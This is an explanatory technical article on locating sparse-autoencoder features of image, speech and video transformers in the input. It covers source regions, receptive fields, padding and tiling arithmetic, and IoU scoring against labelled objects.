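# Attributing internal features of neural networks to image patches, audio intervals and video spans

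## Tokens, features and activation maps

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. One common method is to pick out a *feature*, a direction or unit inside the network whose activation seems to signal one property of the input, and to describe it by the places in the input where it is active. This is fairly easy with a language model, because a person who sees that a feature is active on the words "Monday" and "Thursday" can guess that it stands for days of the week. In images, sound and video, the places are small squares of pixels, slices of a recording or short blocks of frames, and the network's internal vector for such a place may describe something elsewhere in the input. The difficulty starts with how these networks, most of which are transformers, take in their input.

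### How images, sound and video become tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a kind of neural network, for machine translation. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers, all of the same length), each called a *token*. In a language model, a token starts out as a word or a piece of a word. The layers work equally well on vectors from any other source, so applying a transformer to pictures mostly requires a way to cut a picture into a sequence.

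*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. The model flattens the pixel values of each patch into one list (16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers for a colour image) and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a patch token. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's place in the sequence. Without it, the transformer could not distinguish a patch at the top left from an identical one at the bottom right. At the start of training, the position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

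Speech models divide a recording into tokens by time. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*), first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in each of 80 pitch bands over time. Two small convolution layers, which combine neighbouring entries of the table, then reduce it to one token for every 20 milliseconds, so a 30-second segment becomes 1,500 tokens. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) points out that the stretches of sound behind neighbouring tokens overlap. HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021), which learns from speech without transcripts, also produces one token for every 20 milliseconds, but works directly from the raw waveform. People usually call these audio tokens *frames*.

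*ViViT* (2021) describes two ways to divide video into tokens. One is to cut each frame into patches separately. The other is to cut the clip into blocks that span several frames, called tubelets, so that a single token contains some information about change over time. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 at Meta on more than a million hours of video, using tubelets of 2 frames × 16 × 16 pixels.

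Some models combine several kinds of token. *AV-JEPA* (Robson, Mentu and colleagues, 2026) feeds both video and audio to one transformer. Sixteen video frames of 224 × 224 pixels give 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 video tokens. The model treats the spectrogram of an eight-second soundtrack as an image and cuts it into 8 × 50 = 400 patches, so each audio token covers a frequency band as well as a time interval.

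In all these cases, a token begins as a function of one small piece of the input (certain pixels, milliseconds or frames), called its *source region*. If each token continued to depend only on its source region, we could find out what a feature responds to by looking up that region.

### Self-attention and the class token

They do not stay that way, because of self-attention. In each attention layer the model computes three new vectors from every token by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that add up to one (this last operation is the softmax). The output for that token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole sequence at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and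 V, Vaswani and colleagues write

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. Nothing in this formula favours nearby tokens. A patch in one corner of a photograph can draw on the opposite corner in the very first layer.

Two other parts of the design help keep tokens distinct. The model adds the output of attention to the token's previous vector instead of replacing it, so information already in the token can persist from layer to layer. The small network that follows each attention step also processes every token separately. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that only the attention layers in a vision transformer are global. A patch token deep in the network therefore combines information from its own pixels with information that many rounds of attention have brought in from the rest of the image. The proportions depend on what the model has learned and can't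 be determined from the architecture alone.

Some transformers restrict which other tokens a token can draw on. Language models that generate text mask out later positions, so a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it. Some video models apply the same rule to time. In the encoders of *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026), a token can draw only on its own moment and earlier ones, so later frames cannot be the cause of anything found at that token. It can still draw on any token within the permitted frames.

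Many vision models also have one token with no source region at all. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra learned vector, the *class token*, at the front of the sequence. It passes through the same layers as the patches and, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, gathers information from all of them through attention. The classifier at the end of the network reads the class token and nothing else. (With a class token in front, the audio-visual sequence of Robson and colleagues comes to 1,969 tokens.)

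If the training loss depends only on the class token's output, nothing directly trains a patch token to describe its own patch, though patch tokens often do so anyway. *LeVJEPA* (2026) trains a video model with a loss on a single clip-level token and none on the patch tokens. It plots the main directions of variation among the patch tokens of one image, and the tokens group by region and separate the object from its surroundings. A single image is at most illustrative, but it suggests that patch tokens can acquire local content as a by-product of training. This also means that local content is not guaranteed, and in some models the tokens for certain background patches lose most of it.

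### Features and sparse autoencoders

A token's vector in a typical model has several hundred to a few thousand entries, and a single entry tends to respond to many things with no obvious connection. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions and so has to spread them over overlapping directions. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) gives superposition as the reason for its work.

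A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this. It takes a vector h from inside the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b

Here b is a learned offset, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The matrix W_e has one row per feature. The dot product of a row with h − b measures how far h − b points in the direction that the feature detects. The encoder then adds the bias b_e, which shifts the threshold for activation, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The result, z, has many more entries than h, and its k-th entry, z_k, is the activation of feature k. The matrix W_d has one column per feature. The reconstruction ĥ is b plus the columns of the active features, each multiplied by its activation.

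Training pushes ĥ towards h, but this alone would not make the features few or readable, so the early versions added a penalty on the total activation, minimising ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The penalty also shrinks all activations, including the useful ones. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced it with *TopK* selection, an idea that goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). The encoder keeps the k largest activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero. (This k is a count, not the feature number k in z_k.) Gao and colleagues used the method to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and it has since become a standard choice for vision models too.

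The number of active features, k, affects which features the SAE learns. Jacquier and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features on several vision models with k set to 32, 64 and 128. For a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, the share of variance that the plain TopK version reconstructed rose from 0.78 at k = 32 to 0.84 at k = 128. Over the same range, a score for the similarity of the images that activate a feature fell from 0.35 to 0.16. With more active features, the SAE reconstructs the vector better, but each feature is harder to name. The features therefore depend partly on its settings and should not be treated as parts of the model that the SAE simply uncovers.

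SAEs work on any kind of token. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes SAEs for every layer of several vision transformers, each trained on patch and class tokens together. *AudioSAE* (2026) describes SAEs trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound, covering every encoder layer of small versions of Whisper and HuBERT. In this kind of training, the SAE receives one vector at a time, without pixels, neighbouring tokens or a separate record of where the vector came from. A feature therefore describes a vector, and its only link to a region of the input is the token where it was found.

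### Activation maps

To see where feature k is active, researchers run the encoder on the vector h_p at every token p of a chosen layer and record the feature's activation, z_k(p). These values form the feature's *activation map*. For a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches, the map is a 14 × 14 grid, which researchers usually enlarge and lay over the image as a heat map. For speech, the map is a curve over time, and for video, it is a stack of grids. The class token also has a value for each feature, but that value has no location in the image.

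With TopK selection, a zero on the map can mean that the feature's direction is absent from the vector, or that it is present but k other features were stronger at that token. A bright spot shows only that the vector at position p contains the feature. Concluding that the pixels at p show what the feature represents requires assuming that the vector still describes its source region, and self-attention does not guarantee this.

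### Why text is easier

Text tokens also pick up information from other tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much each input word contributes to each internal vector in BERT, an early language model. After the first layer, the median contribution of a token's own word was only 30.6 percent, though that word was typically still the largest single contributor, and a trained lookup could often identify the vector's original word. A feature active on one word of a sentence may therefore well be responding to another.

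Text tokens are units that people can read. A tokenizer splits text using a fixed vocabulary, and the same string means much the same thing wherever it appears. When a feature is active on "bank" in some sentences and not in others, a reader can compare the sentences and form a hypothesis. Image tokens in a vision–language model (a language model that receives image tokens alongside text) have no such vocabulary. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes them as continuous vectors from a vision encoder, which a further learned function projects into the language model. Hsu and colleagues note that speech also has no ready-made lexicon of sound units, that the units vary in length, and that their boundaries are unmarked. A 20-millisecond frame usually captures only part of a speech sound. Patch borders are placed without regard to what the image shows, so one may cut through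 the middle of an ear, for example.

Image tokens also go through a good deal of mixing in the vision encoder before they reach a language model. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) compared each token with its nearest neighbours at the point of entry. Text tokens were close to variants of the same word and took on meaning only over the following layers, while image tokens were already grouped by what they depict. An image token can also depict something outside its own patch. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether verbal descriptions of image tokens fitted the picture, with separate categories for things visible in the marked region, related concepts, and things elsewhere in the image.

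### Where, why and to what effect

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on the left and empty lawn on the right. The activation map for a feature that researchers call "dog" is brightest on a patch of lawn near the right edge. This raises at least three questions.

*Where is the feature active?* At the lawn token. The map answers this by itself, for the layer and the SAE that produced it.

The dog probably caused the activation, even though the bright spot is on the lawn. If so, painting over the dog would make the spot disappear, while painting over some of the grass might change little.

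Knowing where a feature is active and what caused it to activate there isn't enough to tell how the model uses it. A later layer might copy the feature from the lawn token to the class token, in which case the model's answer "dog" could depend on it. Or the later layers might not use it, so that deleting it changes nothing.

These answers can differ even when the map looks sensible. For example, a leash and the person holding it might cause a bright spot on the dog.

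A feature can be most active on a patch that doesn't show what activated it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature they named "Despair" in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It was most active on a patch of bare floor, but tracing the activation back to the input led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They inspected the first 100 features of each layer by eye and found that such misplaced features were scarce in early layers and reached about 14 percent at layer 22.

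Much confusion comes from using evidence about one of these questions to answer another. Comparing maps with outlines that people have drawn around objects, or with the timing of words in a recording, mainly tests where a feature is active. Attribution methods work backwards from an activation to the input to look for its cause, and shifting the input helps to show whether the activation follows the content or stays at a fixed position. Testing whether the model uses a feature generally requires ablation, which means removing a token or a feature and measuring the change in the model's output. Gao and colleagues did this with single features in language models. A method may work well for one of the three questions and badly for the others, so it is useful to test it on inputs where researchers have planted the correct answer.

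## From a token back to pixels, milliseconds and frames

The first step in locating a feature is to calculate each token's source region from the model's settings, such as its image size, patch size, window lengths and strides. This doesn't require running an experiment. An error in the calculation displaces every activation map that follows.

### Undoing padding and resizing

LLaVA-1.5, an open vision–language model from 2023, is a convenient example because it passes one token per patch to its language model. It pads each image to a square and resizes the square to 336 × 336 pixels (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*). With 14-pixel patches, this gives 24 rows of 24 tokens.

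Take a photo 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. Padding adds 280 blank rows above it and 280 below. The resulting square of 1280 × 1280 shrinks by a factor of 1280/336, or about 3.81, so each patch covers 14 × 3.81 ≈ 53.3 original pixels a side. For the token in row i and column j, both counted from 0, the source region in the original photo is

x from 53.3 j to 53.3 (j + 1)

y from 53.3 i − 280 to 53.3 (i + 1) − 280

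The token at row 12, column 12 therefore covers roughly x 640–693 and y 360–413, just below and to the right of the photo's centre. Padding fills 5.25 rows at the top of the grid and 5.25 at the bottom, so 240 of the 576 tokens contain no part of the photo. Features can still be active on these tokens because attention brings information to them.

Stretching the 24 × 24 activation map over the photo works for a model that squashes the whole photo into a square, but not for one that pads it. With padding, the tokens in row 6 cover y 40–93, but the stretched map would show them at y 180–210. The error is small in the middle of the photo and grows towards the top and bottom, so a test on a centred object could easily miss it. Some other models crop the photo instead, so the parts outside the crop have no tokens.

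The class token can cause a smaller error. The patch at row 12, column 12 is number 12 × 24 + 12 = 300 in the sequence, or 301 if a class token occupies position 0. Forgetting the class token shifts the whole map sideways by one patch.

### Convolutions and sound

Speech models usually place convolution layers before the transformer. A convolution slides a short window, the kernel, along its input and moves it by a fixed number of steps, the stride. When layers are stacked, each output depends on a wider and wider stretch of the original signal. This stretch is the output's *receptive field*. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its size. Counting upwards from the input, the rule is

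r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1)), with r_0 = 1

where k_l is the kernel width of layer l and s_l is its stride. A kernel of width k spans k − 1 gaps between neighbouring inputs, and the product of the earlier strides gives the length of each gap in the original signal.

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, describe a speech model with seven such layers in front of its transformer. Hsu and colleagues use the same seven in HuBERT. The recursion gives:

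| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Samples covered | Samples between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 160 | 80 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 240 | 160 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 400 | 320 |

At 16,000 samples per second, each token covers 25 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 20 milliseconds, as Baevski and colleagues report. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (2023) removes the last layer and gives the remaining receptive field as 15 milliseconds, which matches the 240 samples in the sixth row. If the layers add no padding, token t starts at sample 320t, so token 50 covers the interval from 1.000 to 1.025 seconds.

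This interval is already too narrow by the time the token reaches the first attention layer, because wav2vec 2.0 encodes token order by adding the output of another convolution, which spans 128 tokens. By the same recursion, the receptive field grows to 400 + 127 × 320 = 41,040 samples, or about 2.6 seconds. *Fine-tuning wav2vec2 for speaker recognition* (2021) gives 2.5 seconds. The same paper describes a step that normalises each channel of the first layer to zero mean and unit variance over the sequence. A loud noise anywhere in the recording can therefore rescale every token slightly, and the recursion doesn't account for this effect.

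Radford and colleagues compute each column of Whisper's spectrogram from a 25-millisecond window, with a new window every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutions of width 3 follow, the second with a stride of 2. They widen the receptive field from one column to three and then to five, or 25 + 4 × 10 = 65 milliseconds, which *Stride-k Subsampling* also derives. Since the tokens are 20 milliseconds apart, neighbours share 45 milliseconds of sound, and even tokens three places apart share 5. A sharp peak on one token therefore does not locate a sound in time to within 20 milliseconds.

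Placing a Whisper token in a long recording also requires the start time of its 30-second segment. The software has to store these times because segments do not always start at multiples of 30 seconds. When a phrase runs past the end of a segment, Whisper can begin the next segment at the start of that phrase.

### Frames and blocks of frames

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs on DINOv2 and VideoMAE. DINOv2 is an image model that encodes a clip one frame at a time, so sixteen frames give 16 × 256 tokens, with 16 × 16 patches in each frame. VideoMAE is a video model with two-frame tubelets, so sixteen frames give 8 × 196 tokens, with 14 × 14 positions for each pair of frames.

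A VideoMAE token spans two frames, so its position alone doesn't show which frame something happened in. A DINOv2 token comes from one frame, and because DINOv2 processes frames separately, nothing in another frame can have caused an activation there. In VideoMAE, attention connects the entire clip, so the cause may lie several frames away.

Converting frames to seconds also requires the sampling rate. Suppose a video runs at 25 frames per second and the software passes every fourth frame to VideoMAE. The sixth pair consists of sampled frames 10 and 11, counted from 0, which are frames 40 and 44 of the original, at 1.60 and 1.76 seconds. The model never receives the three frames between them, so a flash that appears only in those frames cannot activate any feature.

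### Effective receptive fields

These calculations describe a token as it enters the transformer. After one layer of unrestricted self-attention, its theoretical receptive field is the whole input, or at least everything the model encodes together. *DeciMamba* (2024) notes that this makes the term "receptive field" less informative for transformers. It's more useful to ask how strongly each part of the input influences a token in practice.

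This question predates vision transformers. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that units in convolutional networks use only a fraction of their theoretical receptive field. The paper measured the influence of a pixel x on a unit y by the derivative ∂y/∂x, the rate at which y changes with x. The *effective receptive field* is the region where this influence is not negligible. Central pixels tend to have more influence because they have many more routes through the layers to the unit than pixels at the edge of the field.

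In the simplest case, a linear network of n layers with equal weights, kernels of width k and a stride of one, Luo and colleagues show that influence falls off roughly as a bell curve with standard deviation √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 20 layers of width 3, the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but about 95 percent of the influence along one dimension comes from the middle 15. With 80 layers, the figures are 161 and 29. The effective field grows only in proportion to √n, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to n. Randomly weighted networks came close to this in experiments, and the effective field grew as the researchers trained networks on real images.

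The same argument doesn't carry over to self-attention, so researchers have to measure the effective fields of transformers. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) calculated the gradient of the central token with respect to the pixels and averaged its size over 32 images. The field became much more global about halfway through the network, but the token's own patch still stood out. When they measured the output of attention before the model added it to the token's previous vector, the central patch mattered far less. A token therefore stays tied to its place largely because of this addition step. Even in the last block, tokens were most similar to the image patches at their own positions, although edge tokens also resembled other edge patches.

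Training also affects which patches influence a token. Raghu and colleagues found that some attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) in the early layers of their larger models attended mainly to nearby patches when trained on 300 million images, but not when trained on the much smaller ImageNet alone. In *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that most of the influence on a token in the last layer of several vision transformers came from its own patch, and that adjacent patches counted for more than distant ones. Adjacent patches lost this advantage when the researchers replaced the learned position information with random values. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that receptive fields grew from layer to layer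 in transformers trained on retinal waves, the patterns of activity in the eye before birth, but barely grew in untrained ones.

Two models may also differ in how much context their tokens hold. According to *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), DINOv2's patch tokens hold both local detail and information about nearby regions. The paper's image generator works from these tokens, and it produced worse images when retrained with CLIP's. This is only indirect evidence that CLIP's tokens hold less context, since the images could be worse for other reasons.

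For speech, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, used two methods. They first cut away everything outside a window around a given moment and checked how much the HuBERT vector for that moment changed. From this they put HuBERT's effective context at about 2 seconds on either side, in recordings that averaged 7.8 seconds. They then calculated derivatives for every pair of input and output moments:

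s(t, τ) = √(Σ_k Σ_d (∂h_(t,d) / ∂x_(τ,k))²)

Here h_(t,d) is entry d of the vector at time t, and x_(τ,k) is entry k of the transformer's input at time τ. The influence peaked sharply at τ = t and fell off about equally in both directions. The share from other times rose up to layer 7 of 12 and then levelled off. Separate models trained for particular tasks used the most context for identifying words, less for identifying speech sounds, and the least for tracking pitch.

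*Stride-k Subsampling* compares the similarity between Whisper's tokens before and after the transformer. Before the transformer, similarity declines steadily with distance in time, as the shrinking overlap would predict. After it, similarity drops over the first two steps and then stays nearly flat. For the largest Whisper model on clean read speech, deleting two of every three tokens before the transformer raised the word error rate from 4.31 to 16.20 percent, but deleting them afterwards raised it only to 4.69 percent. This suggests that the transformer spreads information about each moment over several neighbouring tokens. Part of the gap may arise because, with the earlier deletion, the model adds position embeddings to the shortened sequence, which gives the remaining tokens the wrong positions in time.

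On average, a token's source region is a good first guess about where its content comes from, but the guess can be badly wrong for a single feature. A feature is one direction in the vector space, whereas these measurements combine all the entries of a vector, and most also average over many images or recordings. So the average field can peak on the token's own patch even though Han and colleagues found a "Despair" feature on a patch of bare floor. Finding the effective receptive field of one feature requires tracing that feature's activation back to the input.

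### Merging, tiling and resampling

Many multimodal models rearrange or combine tokens before passing them to a language model. InternVL-3.5, the second model that Schaumlöffel and colleagues study, takes image tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and merges every 2 × 2 block of visual tokens into one. This leaves 16 × 16 tokens per tile, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. A token can still be traced to its region, but the grid is half as fine in each direction. Researchers who need a finer position can look for features inside the vision encoder, before the merge.

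InternVL also divides large images into several tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole image, so two tokens cover each pixel. For example, an image of 1344 × 896 pixels fills three columns and two rows of tiles exactly. The pixel at x = 710, y = 490 falls in the middle tile of the bottom row. Its token there is at row 1, column 9, and covers x 700–728 and y 476–504. In the thumbnail, the same pixel belongs to the token at row 8, column 8, which covers x 672–756 and y 448–504. Software can recover both regions exactly as long as it records which tile each token came from.

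Tiling limits which parts of the image can cause an activation. The vision encoder processes each tile separately, so before the language model processes the tokens, a tile token can only contain information from its tile. A thumbnail token can contain information from the entire image. An object that crosses a tile border appears whole only in the thumbnail. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that InternVL relies mainly on the thumbnail to locate objects.

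Resamplers remove the grid altogether. The vision–language models BLIP-2 (2023) and Flamingo (2022), for example, use resamplers called the Q-Former and the Perceiver Resampler. A resampler has a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, which collect information from the visual tokens through attention. Each query produces one output token, and the language model receives these output tokens instead of the patch tokens. Like a class token, each output token has no source region, and the same query may draw on the sky in one photo and a face in the next.

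The attention weights show which visual tokens a query drew on in a particular image, but they don't reliably give the query a position. If a query takes half its information from the top left corner and half from the bottom right, its average position is the middle of the image, from which it took nothing. The visual tokens have also exchanged information with each other by then. An attribution map for that image may still recover a region. Otherwise, the best option is to study features at the patch tokens, before the resampler.

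### Pooled audio and stacked codes

Pooled audio tokens keep their order in time. Two speech language models that *Stride-k Subsampling* examines, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, average neighbouring pairs of encoder tokens, reducing 1,500 tokens to 750. Each pooled token then stands for a 40-millisecond step and, on the arithmetic above, starts from about 85 milliseconds of sound. LLaMA-Omni2 joins every five tokens end to end before projecting them into the language model, which leaves 300 tokens at 100-millisecond steps, each starting from about 145 milliseconds of sound. In both cases the interval can be recovered at the coarser resolution. Averaging gives the two vectors equal weight regardless of their order, while joining keeps the five in separate slots, so the projection can still use their order.

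Deleting tokens renumbers the remaining ones but doesn't change the interval each one covers. The same paper keeps every second token before Whisper's transformer and again after it, leaving 375 tokens that are 80 milliseconds apart. Token 100 is then about 8 seconds into the segment, rather than the 2 seconds implied by the original 20-millisecond steps.

Some audio models can describe a single moment with several codes, which are entries chosen from fixed lists called codebooks. During training, wav2vec 2.0 picks one entry from each of two 320-entry codebooks and joins them to represent one time step. Neural audio codecs, which compress sound, often use more codes per step. The first code gives a rough version of the step's vector, and each later code corrects some of the remaining error.

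The time step is easy to recover. If a model reads eight codes per step as one long sequence, position 803 belongs to step 100, because 803 = 8 × 100 + 3. Some music generators delay each level of the stack by one step relative to the level above, and this offset has to be undone first. All eight codes share the same source interval, so position in the audio cannot separate features found on different levels. A code's level does not correspond to an earlier moment or a particular frequency band either. *AudioSAE* mentions experiments on EnCodec, a codec of this kind, but omits the results because the codec's internal representation was not sparse enough.

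## Comparing image feature maps with labelled objects

The most common way to interpret a visual feature is to run the model and the SAE on a large set of images, find the images or patches where the feature is most active, overlay its activation map on them, and look for something the bright patches have in common. If the patches all show wheels, researchers name the feature "wheel".

Naming a feature from examples is quick and often produces a convincing name, but the name depends on how the researchers chose the examples, and the procedure doesn't measure how well the name fits the feature.

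### Ranking images by their patches

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on the eleventh of the twelve layers of a CLIP vision transformer. It has 49,152 features and takes in all 196 patch tokens as well as the class token, so every feature has a 14 × 14 activation map. To display a map, they multiply each patch of the picture by the feature's activation there, which darkens the inactive patches. In two pictures of hens in different styles, one feature was active on the hen in both, while features for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one.

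Ranking whole images requires a rule for combining the patch values. Lim and colleagues choose example images by the average activation over all patches. To find the main features of an image, a class or a dataset, they count patches instead. If h_ij is a feature's activation at patch j of image i, then

a_i = the number of patches j with h_ij > 0.2

a_class = the sum of a_i over the images in a class

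a_dataset = the sum of a_i over all images

The rule used to rank images affects which ones appear as a feature's top examples. Suppose two images have 200 patches each. A feature has an activation of 8 on two patches of one image, which show a distant bird, and 0.3 on 100 patches of the other, with zero elsewhere. The bird image ranks lower by average activation (0.08 against 0.15) and by number of active patches (2 against 100), but higher by strongest single patch. Averages and counts favour things that fill the picture, so they can produce misleading examples for a feature that responds to small objects.

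The class-level counts identify features that CLIP uses. CLIP classified 68.25 percent of ImageNet images correctly with its original vectors, 64.82 percent with PatchSAE's reconstructions, and 0.1 percent with every feature switched off. Switching off the features with the highest counts for each class sharply reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number of random features had little effect until the number was large. But the researchers switched features off at every token, so the results support their choice of features without testing the locations on the maps.

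Lim and colleagues also used the counts to compare CLIP before and after adapting it to new tasks with a few learned tokens. The most active features for each class stayed nearly the same on most of the 11 datasets. The clearest exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where an average of 6.9 features per class stayed among the most active and 4.1 joined them. Lim and colleagues illustrate their feature maps with many examples but don't score the maps against labelled outlines.

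### Network Dissection

Researchers had worked out a way to do that scoring years before anyone applied SAEs to vision transformers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared single units of convolutional networks with a collection of more than 60,000 images, in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and other concepts, many of them pixel by pixel. The method has four steps:

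1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and set a threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points smoothly.
3. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold. Call this region M(x) for image x.
4. For each concept c, compare M(x) with the labelled region L_c(x):

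IoU_c = Σ |M(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Both sums run over all the images. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The fixed threshold partly explains why that cut-off looks so low. The unit's marked region covers about 0.5 percent of all pixels. If a concept covers 5 percent, the unit can score at most about 0.1, because even a region entirely inside the concept makes up only a tenth of the union.

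Single units often don't correspond to single concepts (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*), so later work has largely moved to SAE features. The comparison with labelled regions works the same way for both.

### How patches limit the score

Take an image of 64 × 64 pixels, cut into a 4 × 4 grid of 16-pixel patches. It shows a square road sign, 32 pixels a side, whose top left corner is at x = 8, y = 8. The sign covers one patch completely, half of each of the four patches beside it, and a quarter of each of the four at the corners. The IoU depends on where the feature is active:

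| Active patches | Pixels shared with the sign | Pixels in either region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fully covered patch | 256 | 1,024 | 0.25 |
| That patch and the four beside it | 768 | 1,536 | 0.50 |
| All nine patches | 1,024 | 2,304 | 0.44 |

No other choice of patches scores higher than 0.50. If the sign moves 8 pixels right and 8 down, it fills four patches exactly, and a feature active on those four scores 1. The feature is equally good in both positions, but in the original position the patch borders halve its best possible score.

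Smaller patches raise the best possible score. With 8-pixel patches and the sign again half a patch out of line, it is 0.68. The best possible score is also higher for larger objects, because a smaller share of their area lies near the edge. A sign 128 pixels a side, half a patch out of line on a grid of 16-pixel patches, can reach 0.81. Comparing raw scores can therefore make features for small objects look worse than features for large ones.

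Enlarging the map smoothly doesn't recover the missing detail. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on one 16×16-pixel patch and 0 on all the others. Bilinear interpolation turns this into a peak that falls to zero at the centres of the neighbouring patches. A threshold of 0.5 then leaves a region of about 157 pixels, smaller than the patch, while a threshold of 0.2 leaves about 490. Neither area depends on the object's outline. Researchers can avoid the problem by rounding the labelled region to whole patches first, though the score then ignores any detail finer than a patch.

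### Scores for SAE maps

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) adapted this test to SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on the vision encoders of the vision–language models Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They gave a written description of each feature to a segmentation model, which marked the matching patches in the five test images where the feature was most active. They then calculated the IoU between these patches and those where the feature's activation was above zero.

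For SAEs on the middle layers, the average scores ranged from 0.198 to 0.228, depending on the encoder and how the researchers obtained the descriptions. An IoU of 0.2 could mean that a feature is active on a fifth of the object and nowhere else, or on the whole object and four times as much area around it. A wrong description or a poor outline from the segmentation model would also lower the score. Patch size is probably not the main cause of the low scores, because the comparison uses whole patches and the scores were similar for Gemma 3, which has 4,096 tokens, and InternVL3, which has 256.

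These scores aren't comparable with those from Network Dissection, because Ferrando and colleagues count every activation above zero and average over only five images per feature. A feature that is active only on golden retrievers could score well for "dog" on its top five images, because those images might show no other breed. In Network Dissection, every other labelled dog in the collection would enlarge the union and lower the score.

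Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled data to assign each DINOv2 patch token to one of 151 classes, then enlarged its 16 × 16 output to the full image. It reached a mean IoU of 0.351 on ADE20K, a standard set of labelled scenes. The comparison with a single feature is rough because the classifier has a different task, in which it can combine every entry of the vector and has to choose between the classes. Still, its score suggests that a perfect match is too high a standard for a single feature found without labels.

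### Language models as labellers

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers increasingly have language models name them. The simplest method is to show a vision–language model the images that activate a feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. Ferrando and colleagues tried this in two ways, with a heat map laid over each image and with the inactive patches covered.

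They also tried a method that needs no example images. They gave the vision encoder a blank white image, added one feature's decoder vector (its column of W_d) to the tokens at every position, and had the language model describe the image. The description, such as "a dense tangle of branches", becomes the feature's label. This shows how the language model interprets the feature once it is present, but not where the feature is normally active or what in a picture activates it, because the researchers added it everywhere.

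To test the labels, the researchers generated images from them and measured how often the feature was more active on a generated image than on a random test image. A score of 0.5 is chance. On Gemma 3, labels from the blank image scored 0.675 and labels from top images with heat maps scored 0.791. Labels made by adding the feature's vector while also showing the top images scored 0.838. Labels from the blank image improved as the language model's size increased from 4 billion parameters to 12 billion and 27 billion.

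Comparison with the blank-image method also showed a weakness in labels from top images. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. With heat maps on Gemma 3, the top-image label named an animal in 125 cases where the blank-image label described a background. One feature's top-image label was about a bird on a branch, while its blank-image label was about the branches. These features are not a random sample, so the figure is not an error rate for all labels, but it shows that a labeller can easily name the main subject of a photo instead of what is under the bright patches.

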